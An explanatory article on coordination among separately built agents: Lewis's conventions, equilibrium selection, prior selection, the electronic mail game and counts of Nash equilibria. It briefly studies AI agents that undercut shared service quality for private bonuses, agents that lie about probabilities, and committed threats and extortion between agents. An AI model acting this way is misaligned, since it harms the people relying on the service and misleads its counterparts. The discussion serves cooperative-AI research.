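# Coordination conventions among agents: how many there are, how they are found and what keeps them stable

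## What a coordination convention is

In game theory and philosophy, a convention is a pattern of behaviour that each agent prefers to follow if the others follow it, even though another pattern could have worked. Driving on the right is the usual example. An agent is anything that chooses among actions, such as a person, a firm or a computer program. Conventions matter to people who build software agents because agents from different companies may have to work together even though the companies never discussed how.

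Suppose two such agents must exchange data. Each can use format A or format B, and must choose one before learning the other's choice. If they choose different formats, the exchange fails and neither company gains anything. If both use A, the first company gains 4 and the second gains 1, perhaps because the first company's other systems already use A. If both use B, each company gains 2. In the table, the first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

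| | Second agent uses A | Second agent uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent uses A** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **First agent uses B** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The payoffs come from *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021), a study of what happens when separate "principals" train agents and then release them into a shared environment. A principal is the person or organisation that builds or deploys an agent and whose interests the agent serves. Here the two companies are the principals.

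### Three equilibria in one small game

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which no agent can gain by switching alone. Both agents using A is a Nash equilibrium because if the first alone switched to B, its payoff would fall from 4 to 0, and if the second alone switched, its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Both using B is a Nash equilibrium for the same reason.

In the third equilibrium, both agents choose at random. Let q be the probability that the second agent uses A. The first agent then expects 4q from using A and 2(1 − q) from using B. These are equal when q = 1/3, so the first agent then loses nothing by choosing at random. Let p be the probability that the first agent uses A. The second agent expects p from A and 2(1 − p) from B, and these are equal when p = 2/3. So if the first agent uses A with probability 2/3 and the second uses A with probability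 1/3, neither can do better by changing its own probability, and this is also a Nash equilibrium.

The mixed equilibrium is bad for both agents. The first uses A while the second uses B with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and the reverse happens with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, so the exchange fails 5/9 of the time. The first agent's expected payoff is 4/3 and the second's is 2/3. Each would do better if both always used the format it likes less, since the first gets 2 when both use B and the second gets 1 when both use A.

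Economists call an outcome Pareto-optimal if nobody can improve it for one agent without making another worse off. The outcomes where both companies choose A or both choose B are Pareto-optimal, because switching between them helps one company and hurts the other. The mixed equilibrium is not Pareto-optimal, so the fact that an outcome is an equilibrium guarantees very little about how good it is.

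The mixed equilibrium is wasteful because the agents randomise separately. If both could see the same fair coin, and used A on heads and B on tails, they would never mismatch, and their expected payoffs would be 3 and 1.5. Robert Aumann named this kind of arrangement a correlated equilibrium, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the traffic light as an everyday case. The agents still face the original difficulty, though, because they have to settle beforehand that they will use the coin and that heads means A.

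### Lewis's account of convention

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis wanted to explain how a language could rest on convention when its first speakers had no language in which to agree on one. He answered that a convention needs only expectations that fit together, not an agreement. In his first, rough definition, a regularity in a population's behavior in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects everyone else to conform, and everyone prefers to conform if the others do. Past conformity gives people reason to expect more of it, and that expectation gives them reason to conform again.

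One of Lewis's examples comes from Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone exchange used to cut off local calls after three minutes. If both parties rang back, or neither did, they stayed disconnected. Residents came to follow a rule that the original caller rings back and the other waits. The rule gives the two parties different actions, so a convention need not have everyone do the same thing. Residents could instead have had the called party ring back, or the older of the two. Lewis allowed some alternatives to be better than others, as long as each person would do his part if the others did theirs. Both using A can thus be a convention between the two data-exchanging agents even though the second would rather use B. The mixed equilibrium does not qualify as a convention, because neither agent has any preference for doing its part in it.

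Lewis's later definition is more demanding. It adds that the facts about conformity and preference are common knowledge (everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on), and that each person wants to conform and wants the others to conform too. *Convention* remains the starting point for the subject, and *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's account as still arguably the received view in philosophy. But philosophers have attacked nearly every clause, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated society whose members believe that theirs is the only possible language. They do not know that they had an alternative, yet their language still seems conventional. Robert Sugden objected to the requirement that people want others to conform. Two academics who swap houses every summer may each keep the other's house tidy for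 as long as the other does the same, but this arrangement does not meet Lewis's definition because the underlying game has no outcome of the kind he requires.

*Convention for One* questions another assumption, that conventions need a group. A woman who wakes at night and can't remember whether she has taken her pill starts tipping the bottle over after she takes it. She could equally have used an upright bottle to mean the same thing. Her earlier and later selves face a coordination problem because the later one doesn't know what the earlier one did. This unusual case isolates the feature that also matters in the data exchange: each choice depends on another choice that the chooser cannot observe.

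These disputes do not affect the two conditions given at the start of this section, that each agent prefers to conform if the others do and that an alternative exists. Both are easy to check against a payoff table, without assuming anything about what the agents know of each other's minds.

### When the better convention is the riskier one

In the two-format game the agents disagree about which equilibrium is better, but agents can also fail when they agree completely. In the stag hunt, an example Lewis took from Rousseau, hunters who stay together can catch a stag and eat well, but if even one deserts to catch a rabbit, the stag escapes. The payoffs below are for a version with two agents, who each choose between a joint project and working alone.

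| | Second agent joins | Second agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent joins** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **First agent works alone** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both agents join, they are in a Nash equilibrium, since either would drop from 4 to 3 by switching to working alone. If both work alone, they are also in equilibrium, since either would drop from 3 to 0 by joining. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each joins with probability 3/4. Only the equilibrium in which both join is Pareto-optimal, but joining is risky, while working alone guarantees 3. An agent that thinks its partner will join with probability r expects 4r from joining, so it should join only if r is above 3/4.

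Lewis measured how hard an equilibrium is to reach by how confident each agent must be that the others will do their part. In his extreme example, a millionaire offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him $10, but keeps whatever he receives if even one does not. The men would all gain if they all paid, but Lewis said he would keep his $10.

Lewis held that working alone is a convention because each agent prefers to work alone if the other does. Seumas Miller has argued that it fails Lewis's own later definition, since an agent that works alone gets 3 whatever the other does and so has no reason to want the other to work alone too. Lewis's verdict stands on the looser definition, which is more useful for a designer because a population can be stuck with a pattern that everyone would like to leave for the same reason that it can be held to a good one.

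### Choice among equilibria, and temptation

Stastny and colleagues sort coordination problems by the agents' preferences. A pure coordination problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria among which all agents are indifferent. The data exchange would be a pure coordination problem if each matching choice of format gave both companies a payoff of 1, and any way of settling on a format would then do. A bargaining problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the agents' preferences conflict, as in the two-format game. There, the total payoff is larger if both companies choose A (5 against 4), but the split is more equal if both choose B, so reasonable rules of fair division can favour different formats.

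The stag hunt fits neither description, since it has only one Pareto-optimal equilibrium. Like the games that do fit, it would be easy for an agent that was certain of its partner's choice. The agent would match its partner's format, or join the project if its partner was going to join.

The prisoner's dilemma works differently. Two prisoners must each decide whether to confess, and in Lewis's version the payoffs are as follows.

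| | Second prisoner confesses | Second prisoner stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **First prisoner confesses** | −8, −8 | −1, −10 |
| **First prisoner stays silent** | −10, −1 | −2, −2 |

Each prisoner does better by confessing, whatever the other does. If the other confesses, confessing yields −8 instead of −10, and if the other stays silent, it yields −1 instead of −2. The game's only Nash equilibrium is for both to confess, although both would prefer the outcome in which both stay silent. Being certain that the other would stay silent doesn't help, because a prisoner would still gain by confessing.

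The distinction matters because solving one problem can leave the other unsolved. An enforceable contract to stay silent would solve the prisoner's dilemma, and its terms would be obvious. In the two-format game, the agents could also sign a contract, but they would still have to decide which format to write into it. Stastny and colleagues make a similar point about machine learning research. They say that researchers usually study games that, like the prisoner's dilemma, have one obvious way to cooperate, which makes it relatively easy for separate designers to choose compatible agents. The contrast is less sharp when the same agents meet repeatedly, because repetition can create new equilibria, including cooperative ones in the prisoner's dilemma.

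### Three meanings of "protocol"

Engineers often say that two agents can work together because they share a protocol. "Protocol" can mean a message format, a convention, or a procedure for reaching a convention, and the claim is much stronger in some of these senses than in others.

A message format specifies how to lay out data and what each field means. The format itself depends on a convention, as Lewis showed with signalling. If a sender has two signals for two states of the world, it can assign them either way, provided that the receiver uses the same assignment. But two agents that fully understand both formats A and B still face the problem in the table at the start of this section, because they can use either format but have not decided which.

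If both agents regularly use A, each because the other does, they have a convention. They avoid mismatches for as long as the pattern holds. We can't infer from this what they would do with a third agent from a company where everyone uses B.

A coordination protocol is a rule or procedure by which agents arrive at a convention or carry it out. One example is "the agent that opens the connection names the format, and the other adopts it". With selfish agents, this rule leads to A when the first agent opens the connection and B when the second does, so the choice of procedure can also determine who benefits. The rule also requires a channel for the opening message and a shared way to read it. Another company might have built its agents to follow a different rule, such as "the agent that receives the connection names the format". If each agent follows the rule that lets it name the format, the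 first insists on A and the second on B, and they now need a convention for which rule to follow.

### Equilibrium strategies that fail together

A designer who knows nothing about the partner can still guarantee an agent a minimum expected payoff. If the first agent uses A with probability 1/3, it expects 4/3 whether the partner uses A or B. The second agent can guarantee itself an expected 2/3 by using A with probability 2/3. These are the payoffs of the mixed equilibrium, so each agent gets less than it would from the matching outcome it likes less. To expect more, an agent needs some basis for predicting what its partner will do.

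A Nash equilibrium alone does not ensure coordination when a game has more than one. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, treats the agents that principals deploy as moves in a game, and would like those agents to be in equilibrium, so that no principal has an incentive to switch to a different design given the agents that the others deploy. Equilibrium selection is the question of which of several equilibria the agents play, or should play, and separate developers may answer it differently.

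Suppose the first company trains its agent with partners that use A, and the second trains its agent with partners that use B. Each agent learns the best reply to its training partners, and each plays its part in a Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium. When the two agents meet, the first uses A, the second uses B, and both companies get 0. An equilibrium strategy is a best reply only to the other strategies in the same equilibrium, and it can fail completely against a partner whose strategy comes from a different equilibrium.

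## Finding out why two agents fail to coordinate

When the two data-exchanging agents mismatch, the record is the same whatever the cause: one used A, the other used B, and both companies got 0. But the right repair depends on the cause. A contract won't help if the agents use the same name for different formats, and a shared vocabulary won't help if each agent insists on the format that favours its own company. The table lists five possible causes and how a designer can recognise each.

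| Cause | Sign |
|---|---|
| The agents want different equilibria | Each insists on the outcome that favours it, and swapping their payoffs swaps what they insist on |
| They learned different conventions | Each does well with partners from its own training, and swapping the payoffs changes nothing |
| They lack shared names for the options | They announce the same choice and then act differently |
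| They hold different beliefs about each other | Each acts sensibly on its own estimates, but the estimates conflict |
| They model different games | If a designer has each write down the options and payoffs, the two tables differ |

Several of these causes can occur in the same encounter. It may also be that none of them applies, because the outcome everyone would like is not an equilibrium. A designer should rule that out before testing for anything else.

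### When there is no good equilibrium to find

*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes two AI agents that together provide a service. Each chooses a quality level from 0 to 7 for its own part. The overall quality of the service is the lower of the two numbers, and this is all that humans care about. The agents care about overall quality too, but each also gets a bonus of 4 if its own number is lower, 2 if the numbers are equal and 0 if its own number is higher.

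If both choose 7, each gets 7 + 2 = 9. If one of them drops to 6, it gets 6 + 4 = 10 and the other gets 6. If both choose 6, each gets 8, and an agent that drops to 5 gets 9. At every level, going one step below the other agent lowers quality by 1 and raises the bonus by 2. The only equilibrium is for both to choose 0, which gives each of them 2. Game theorists call this the Traveler's Dilemma, and Conitzer and Oesterheld say that typical learning algorithms would end up at this equilibrium.

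They call the agents almost perfectly aligned with the human aim because neither agent's payoff is ever more than 4 away from overall quality. That gap may seem large on a scale of 7, but adding quality levels while keeping the same bonus makes it as small as one likes relative to the scale, and the agents still undercut each other all the way down.

A designer can recognise such a game by telling one agent, truthfully, what the other is going to do. In the two-format game this solves the problem, because the agent matches its partner. Here, if an agent learns that its partner will choose 7, it chooses 6. No method of choosing among equilibria can help, because there is only one. The designer has to change the game, for example by having the agents meet repeatedly.

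### Different wants, different habits, different names

In the two-format game, the first company's agent may hold out for A, which gives it 4, while the second's holds out for B, which gives it 2 instead of 1. Conitzer and Oesterheld warn that when a game has several good equilibria, each player may pick one that is slightly better for itself than for the others, and the combination may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

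Two agents that have learned different habits produce the same mismatch. A designer can tell the cases apart by swapping the payoffs, so that the first agent now gets 1 from A and 2 from B, while the second gets 4 from A and 2 from B. Agents that pursue their own advantage will switch, with the first insisting on B, while agents that act from habit will choose as before. The designer can also compare how well each agent does with partners from its own training (self-play) and with strangers (cross-play). An agent that does well in self-play but badly in cross-play has probably learned a convention that the strangers don't share. An agent may also insist on an option because of a fairness rule rather than self-interest, and Stastny and colleagues tested this possibility in experiments. Swapping the payoffs can then mislead, because an agent that always favours the larger total will choose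 A before and after the swap and so appear to act from habit.

Agents can also fail to coordinate after they have agreed, if they understand the agreement differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) develops an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a couple, Liz and Robert, lose each other in a department store with four floors. They need to go to the same floor, and neither cares which. Suppose they agree on the second floor in a short phone call. If Robert counts the ground floor as the first and Liz doesn't, they will wait one floor apart, each sure that the other has broken the agreement. Two programs that both promise to use "the current version" of a format can fail in the same way. This kind of failure can be recognized when agents announce the same choice but act differently. The remedy is to identify options by something both agents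 can check, such as a sample file, because further messages in the same ambiguous terms only repeat the error.

### Clifton's learning game

Developers who mean well and even agree on what a good outcome is can still release agents with incompatible habits. Clifton shows this with a model in which several principals each deploy one agent at the same time, and the agents then act for them indefinitely. Each agent tries to maximise a reward function that captures exactly what its principal values. Clifton assumes this to separate coordination from the problem of building agents with the right goals.

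The agent of principal i is a learning algorithm, σᵢ, which turns everything the agent has observed so far into its next action. Let σ be the full list of algorithms that the principals deploy, and let Vᵢ(σ) be the long-run reward that principal i can expect from that list, with later rewards counting for less. Choosing an algorithm is each principal's only move in this "learning game". The list σ is an equilibrium of the game if, for every principal i and every other algorithm σᵢ′ that it could have deployed,

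Vᵢ(σᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(σᵢ′, σ₋ᵢ),

where σ₋ᵢ stands for the algorithms of all the other principals.

Clifton would also like the list to maximize a welfare function, which scores outcomes for all the principals together, for example by summing their rewards. The principals would then have reason to accept the list, because it is fair by a standard they share, and to stick to it, because none of them gains by deploying something else.

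The equilibrium selection problem is that many lists can pass both tests. In the version of the data exchange where either match gives each company a payoff of 1, agents maximise the sum of payoffs whether they all use A or all use B. Two developers who agree to maximise that sum can therefore still build agents that mismatch, like the separately trained agents described earlier.

Clifton's example is a repeated game of Chicken, in which each agent wants the other to give way and both suffer if neither does. The payoffs are unequal, so there is more than one way to be fair. If the agents take turns giving way, the first averages 1.75 per round and the second 0.5. If the first gives way twelve times for every seven by the second, each averages about 0.9. A developer could defend either pattern, and both can be equilibria, because agents in a repeated game can punish departures from almost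 any pattern (the folk theorem gives the range). If one team trains its agents to take turns and another trains its agents to equalise payoffs, each agent may treat the other's move as a violation when the patterns first diverge, and begin to punish it.

Clifton concludes that nobody can judge whether an agent is safe by studying it in isolation, because its behaviour depends on how other developers have built theirs. He lists remedies that require different amounts of agreement. The principals could build a single agent together, which would remove any need for enforcement. They could agree on the whole list of algorithms. Failing that, they could agree only on the procedures their agents will follow in the most dangerous encounters. This last remedy works only if the agents also have a way to handle what they don't know about each other.

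### When agents hold different beliefs about each other

Agents usually have private information, such as what they want or can do. The standard tool for such cases is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. Each agent has one of several possible types and knows only its own, and it takes the action that is best on average, given how likely the other agents are to be of each type. The definition normally includes a common prior, the assumption that agents start from the same probabilities and that their beliefs differ only because of what they have observed.

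Economists rely heavily on this assumption. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why they let people have personal utilities but not personal probabilities, when the theory of expected utility derives both separately for each person. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2006), in *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World*, test what they describe as the most common justification, that enough shared experience will remove disagreements. This justification gives little reason to expect a common prior among agents from different companies, which may have no shared experience when they first meet. Clifton adds that an agent may have many reasonable priors available. This is especially likely if its beliefs are a complicated property of a neural network and concern other agents' private information, which is hard to learn by observation. He calls the need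 to settle on one the prior selection problem.

His example is a threat. One agent, the threatener, demands resources from another, the target, and says it will do something terrible if the target refuses. The threatener may be committed to carrying out the threat, or it may be bluffing. If a bluffer would send the same message, the message alone doesn't change the target's estimate of how likely the threat is to be real.

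Suppose the target loses 10 if it yields and 50 if the threat is carried out. If it thinks the threat is real with probability p, it will lose 50p on average by refusing, so it should yield if 50p is greater than 10, or p is above 0.2. Carrying out the threat would be the worst outcome for the threatener too, so a committed threatener makes the threat only if it expects the target to yield. It therefore has to guess p. The table shows what happens when it guesses right and when it guesses wrong.

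| Target's estimate that the threat is real | Threatener's guess at that estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | Threat made, target yields and loses 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | No threat, since it would fail |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | No threat, although it would have worked |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | Threat made, target refuses, threat carried out |

In the last row, the target refuses because it expects to lose 50 × 0.1 = 5 by refusing and 10 by yielding. The threatener expected it to yield and has bound itself to act, so the target loses 50 and the threatener gets its worst outcome, although each chose correctly given what it believed. A small error is enough to cause this. For example, the target might put the chance that the threatener will act at 0.19 while the threatener guesses that the target's estimate is 0.21.

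A common prior prevents this outcome because the threatener then knows what the target will do, but it doesn't protect the target from extortion, as the first row shows. A designer can recognize this cause because each choice the agents make is reasonable on its own, and the disaster disappears when the designer reruns the encounter with both agents using the same number.

Clifton points out that if the agents report their probabilities and use the average, they have reasons to lie. Suppose both believe the probability is 0.3. If the target reports 0, the average falls to 0.15, and a threatener that accepts this figure will not make the threat. The threatener has the opposite incentive, and could raise the average to at least 0.5 by reporting 1. Clifton suggests instead that the principals agree beforehand on a formula that measures how well a probability fits data both agents have seen,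 and that the agents use the probability that fits best. If the formula is squared error and the shared record contains ten refused threats, three of which were carried out, the best-fitting probability is 0.3. The principals would still have to agree on which past threats belong in the record. Clifton leaves open how an agent should decide whether to use such a procedure in a given encounter.

### Is the unknown partner the real problem?

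In the discussion of the post, Rohin Shah objected to framing the problem in terms of priors and equilibria. He thought the problem was simply that the best action depends on who the partner is, and an agent that is wrong about its partner can do arbitrarily badly. An agent with complete probabilistic beliefs about its partner would avoid this, but Shah argued that two agents can't both have such beliefs about each other. If they did, A's beliefs about B would include beliefs about A itself, which he thought usually impossible. He also worried that solutions designed for ideal reasoners would fail in the situations that real agents face.

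Another participant, Michael Dennis, replied that game theory has a standard way around the regress. Both agents assign probabilities to the same set of possible worlds, and each world includes a description of what every agent remembers. A's beliefs about B's beliefs then follow from the probabilities A assigns to those worlds. The agents must agree on the set of worlds, but Dennis noted that they can assign them different probabilities. Clifton accepted that a common prior stops the regress, but added that choosing one raises the prior selection problem again. He also thought the formal treatment, which Shah considered unnecessary, was useful because it shows that the problem remains even for agents that reason perfectly.

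Shah's framing is a reason to build agents that can cope with a partner they have misjudged, while Clifton's is a reason for principals to make agreements before deployment, so that the agents know what they are facing. Shah replied that principals who could coordinate so completely might as well deploy one agent. That is true of complete coordination, but principals may have time to agree on only a few rules, and their agents could then know a good deal about each other and still fail to coordinate.

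### Common knowledge and the electronic mail game

If agents fail to coordinate because they are uncertain about each other, a few messages may not be enough to fix it. Each agent's choice depends on what it expects the other to expect. Robert should go to the second floor only if he thinks Liz will, and she will go only if she thinks he will, and so on without end. Common knowledge would settle the matter. It requires that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Lewis included it in his later definition of convention. Mutual knowledge requires only that each person knows. If every student in a class has heard privately that the teacher will be late, they have mutual knowledge, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once a student says it aloud in front of everyone, each student also knows that the others know.

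*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that agents can exchange many messages and still be far from common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version in which Lizzi and Joanna want to eat together at whichever of a restaurant's two branches their favourite chef is working at that day. He is at the first branch with probability 0.51 and at the second, inside a hotel, with probability 0.49. Only Lizzi learns where he is. If he is at the hotel, the payoffs are as follows, with Lizzi's first.

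| | Joanna goes to the first branch | Joanna goes to the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| **Lizzi goes to the first branch** | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
| **Lizzi goes to the hotel** | −4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the chef is at the first branch, they each get 2 if they meet there and nothing if they meet at the hotel. Arriving at the hotel alone always costs 4 because of the parking fee. Without communication, the best they can do is always go to the first branch, for an expected payoff of 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 each. If the chef's location were common knowledge, they could each get 2 every time.

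Lizzi and Joanna agree that Lizzi will e-mail Joanna only when the chef is at the hotel. Their computers automatically confirm every message, including confirmations, but each message has some chance, say 0.1, of getting lost. *Rubinstein's Proof* (Vanderschraaf and Sillari, 2022) sets out the argument one message at a time.

1. Suppose Joanna receives nothing. Either the chef is at the first branch (probability 0.51) or Lizzi's message got lost (0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). The first explanation is about ten times as likely, so Joanna goes to the first branch.
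2. Suppose Lizzi has sent her message and receives no confirmation. Either her message got lost (0.1) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The probability that her own message got lost is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, and in that case Joanna goes to the first branch. Going to the hotel therefore pays Lizzi at most −4 × 0.53 + 2 × 0.47, or about −1.2, while going to the first branch pays 0. She goes to the first branch, although she knows that the chef isn't there.
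3. Suppose Joanna received the message but her confirmation gets no answer. It is again slightly more likely that her confirmation got lost than that the answer did. If it got lost, Lizzi is in the position just described and goes to the first branch, so Joanna does too.

The same reasoning applies after any number of confirmations. The last message sent is more likely to have gone missing than the reply to it, because a reply can get lost only if the message arrives. A more reliable network doesn't change this. If messages get lost with probability ε, the chance that one's own last message is the missing one is 1/(2 − ε), which is above one half however small ε is. Lizzi and Joanna are therefore no closer to coordinating after seventeen confirmations than after none. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) found that the result also holds with more realistic timing of messages and in larger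 groups.

People don't behave like this. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, cites several experiments on close variants in which many people take the risky action after a few messages. He allows that those people could be irrational, but people also coordinate in many everyday situations with the same structure, and he does not accept that all of them are making a mistake. He traces the paradox to the assumption that the agents have common knowledge of each other's rationality, which the models need but real people don't have. In the restaurant game, Lizzi should go to the hotel if she gives more than a 2/3 chance to Joanna's going, since 2q − 4(1 − q) is positive when q is above 2/3. Once she has received a confirmation, she knows that Joanna got her message. If she also thinks it likely enough that Joanna simply goes to the hotel on hearing that the chef is there,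 she should go too, whether or not any more messages arrive.

Lederman's solution depends on what agents believe about each other, so it is less reassuring for a designer whose agents reason strictly and expect others to do the same. Changing how the news travels may be more dependable. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* adds a mediator who informs both players in the same way, and shows that they can coordinate on the riskier option if messages fail rarely enough. Suppose a mediator separately notifies Lizzi and Joanna when the chef is at the hotel, and each notice has probability ε of being lost. If each goes to the hotel whenever she receives a notice, then someone who has received one has an expected payoff of 2(1 − ε) − 4ε from going, which is positive if ε is below 1/3. They can therefore coordinate with one notice each and no common knowledge, even though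 an endless exchange of confirmations failed. A forum post, *contra common knowledge*, argues more broadly that common knowledge never occurs in the real world and is less important than people usually claim.

The survey *Common Knowledge and Interactive Behaviors* (2000) treats common knowledge as essential for solving coordination problems but shows that more of it can do harm where interests conflict. In the two-format game, for example, the second company has to accept a payoff of 1 once it is common knowledge that the first company's agent always uses A and that the first company cannot change it.

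### When agents model different games

In all the failures so far, the agents have the same game in mind. Clifton (2021) observes in *Collaborative game specification* that real agents may use different models of their interaction, or may not reason from a game-theoretic model at all. This makes it harder to guarantee that they will avoid conflict, even if each model contains an outcome that both agents would prefer over conflict.

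Suppose the first agent in the data exchange assumes there is only one round. It uses A, expecting the second agent to take 1 rather than nothing. The second agent assumes that a failed exchange will run again the next day. It uses B, willing to give up 1 today if that gets it 2 on every later day. Both companies get 0. Giving the agents a common probability would not help, because the first agent's model has no next day to apply it to. The disagreement becomes visible only when each agent has to write down the options, the payoffs and what happens after a mismatch.

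Clifton proposes that agents exchange their models and settle on a shared one before they bargain, then play an equilibrium of the shared game. An agent could gain by misdescribing the game, for example by understating what it has to lose, so each agent must refuse to continue if the other's description differs too much from its own. Refusing limits what a liar can gain, but it also excludes honest agents whose models differ that much, and they are the ones who most need a shared model.

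## Counting the possible conventions

Two agents that agree on a game's options and payoffs can still have many conventions to choose from. The number matters to a designer, who could test an agent against three conventions but not against three million. The number depends heavily on what one counts. A game in which two agents must match on one of ten options has 10 conventions and 1,023 Nash equilibria. If conventions that differ only in the names of the options count as the same, there is only one. If the agents play the game repeatedly, they have infinitely many.

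### Matching on one of n options

Suppose the data-exchanging agents can choose among n formats, and each company gets 1 if the agents' choices match and 0 if they don't. In a pure equilibrium, each agent always uses a single format. This game has n pure equilibria, one for each format, and each is a convention.

The agents can also randomise over any group of formats. Suppose both choose from the same three of the ten with equal probability. Each format in the group matches the other agent's choice one time in three, and a format outside it never does, so neither agent gains by changing its strategy.

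There are no other equilibria. An agent does best by using only the formats that its partner uses most often, so in equilibrium every format either agent uses must be among the other's most frequent. That is possible only if both use the same formats and use each of them equally often. The game therefore has exactly one equilibrium for each non-empty group of formats, which makes 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria for n formats. Two formats give 3 equilibria and ten give 1,023.

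Only the 10 pure equilibria among those 1,023 are conventions. The other 1,013 are mixed and give each agent an expected payoff between 1/10 and 1/2. A program that returned one of the 1,023 at random would return a convention less than 1% of the time. The counts stay the same if some formats have higher payoffs than others, as in the two-format game, because the agents can adjust their probabilities until every format they mix over is equally attractive.

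### The Quint-Shubik conjecture

In 1997 Thomas Quint and Martin Shubik conjectured that a nondegenerate game with n options for each of two agents has at most 2ⁿ − 1 equilibria. A game is degenerate if some strategy has more best replies than the number of options it uses. Degenerate games can have infinitely many equilibria. For example, if two agents get the same payoff whatever they do, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium.

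The conjecture is true for up to four options and false for six. Von Stengel's 1999 counterexample, which he recalls in *Rank-1 Games With Exponentially Many Nash Equilibria* (2012), is a 6 × 6 game with 75 equilibria, where the conjecture allows at most 63. The case of five options stayed open until Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel proved in *A Stable-Set Bound and Maximal Numbers of Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games* (2024) that the maximum is 31.

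| Options for each agent | Pure equilibria of the matching game | All its equilibria | Most equilibria in any non-degenerate game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 15 | 15 |
| 5 | 5 | 31 | 31 |
| 6 | 6 | 63 | between 75 and 111 |

The proofs use geometry to count equilibria. The payoffs define a many-sided solid for each agent, whose corners represent strategies that could be part of an equilibrium. No two equilibria share a corner, so a game can't have more equilibria than the solid has corners. In the matching game, the solid is an n-dimensional cube with 2ⁿ corners. One corner represents no strategy, and each of the others corresponds to an equilibrium.

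With five options a solid can have as many as 42 corners, so Ickstadt and colleagues had to show that at most 32 are usable. They used the fact that equilibria come in two kinds, equal in number if the corner that stands for no strategy is included, and that two neighbouring corners can't hold equilibria of the same kind. They applied this rule by computer to 159,375 types of solid and used further arguments for the rest. The equal split also explains why every non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. The two-format game has three, for example, and the prisoner's dilemma has one.

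The counterexample has limited relevance to counting conventions. In a non-degenerate game each option has a single best reply, so an n × n game has at most n pure equilibria. At least 69 of the counterexample's 75 equilibria are therefore mixed. Ickstadt, Theobald and von Stengel note in *Equilibrium Numbers in Non-Square Bimatrix Games* (2026) that the payoffs need high precision to produce so many equilibria, which makes such games unlikely to arise in practice. If two agents always receive identical payoffs, the maximum number of equilibria is still 2ⁿ − 1, as Quint and Shubik proved in 2002.

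The 2026 paper also covers games in which one agent has fewer options than the other. If one has three options and the other has n, with n at least five, the maximum number of equilibria is 2n + 1. A 3 × 10 game has at most 21 equilibria, of which at most three are pure. A designer who controls only one of the agents can still reduce the number of possible conventions by restricting that agent's options.

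### Random games and common interest

The matching game has as many conventions as a non-degenerate game of its size can have. To find out how many a typical game has, researchers fill the payoff table with random numbers and count the equilibria.

Suppose we draw every payoff independently at random. A cell of an n × n table is a pure equilibrium if the first agent's payoff there is the highest of the n it could get given its partner's choice, and the same is true for the second agent. Each condition holds with probability 1/n, so a cell is an equilibrium with probability 1/n². The table has n² cells, so the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly 1 for every n. As n grows, the distribution of this number approaches a Poisson distribution with mean 1. *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) credits this result to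 Powers (1990). Agents whose interests are unrelated therefore seldom have many conventions to choose from. A large game of this kind has no pure equilibrium about 37% of the time, one about 37% of the time, and two or more about 26% of the time.

Agents with common interests have far more. Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022), in *Best-Response dynamics in two-person random games with correlated payoffs*, start with independent payoffs and then, in each cell, replace the second agent's payoff with the first's with probability p. For an n × n game they find that the expected number of pure equilibria is

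p · n²/(2n − 1) + (1 − p).

| Share of cells with identical payoffs (p) | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 25.6 |
| 1 | 5.3 | 50.3 |

A cell is more likely to be an equilibrium when payoffs are identical, because whatever is best for one agent is also best for the other. The cell only has to hold the highest number among the 2n − 1 cells in its row and column, whereas with independent payoffs it has to pass a separate test for each agent. When n is 100, the chance that a given cell is an equilibrium is 1 in 199 with identical payoffs, compared with 1 in 10,000 with independent payoffs.

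These conventions aren't equally good, though. When both agents get the same payoff in each cell and no two cells tie, one cell is best for both, so a random common-interest game resembles the stag hunt more than the matching game. Both agents prefer the same convention but can still end up at one of the other 49.

The total number of equilibria, including mixed ones, grows much faster. Berg and Weigt estimate it for large random games with N options per agent in *Entropy and typical properties of Nash equilibria in two-player games*, using methods from the physics of disordered materials. They vary the correlation between the two agents' payoffs from −1, where one agent's gain is always the other's loss, to 1, where the payoffs are identical. There is a single equilibrium at −1, but at every higher correlation the typical number grows exponentially with N, and it is largest when the payoffs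 are identical. Berg calculates the number for identical payoffs more exactly in *Statistical mechanics of random two-player games*, as about e^(0.358N), or roughly 60 million equilibria for 50 options.

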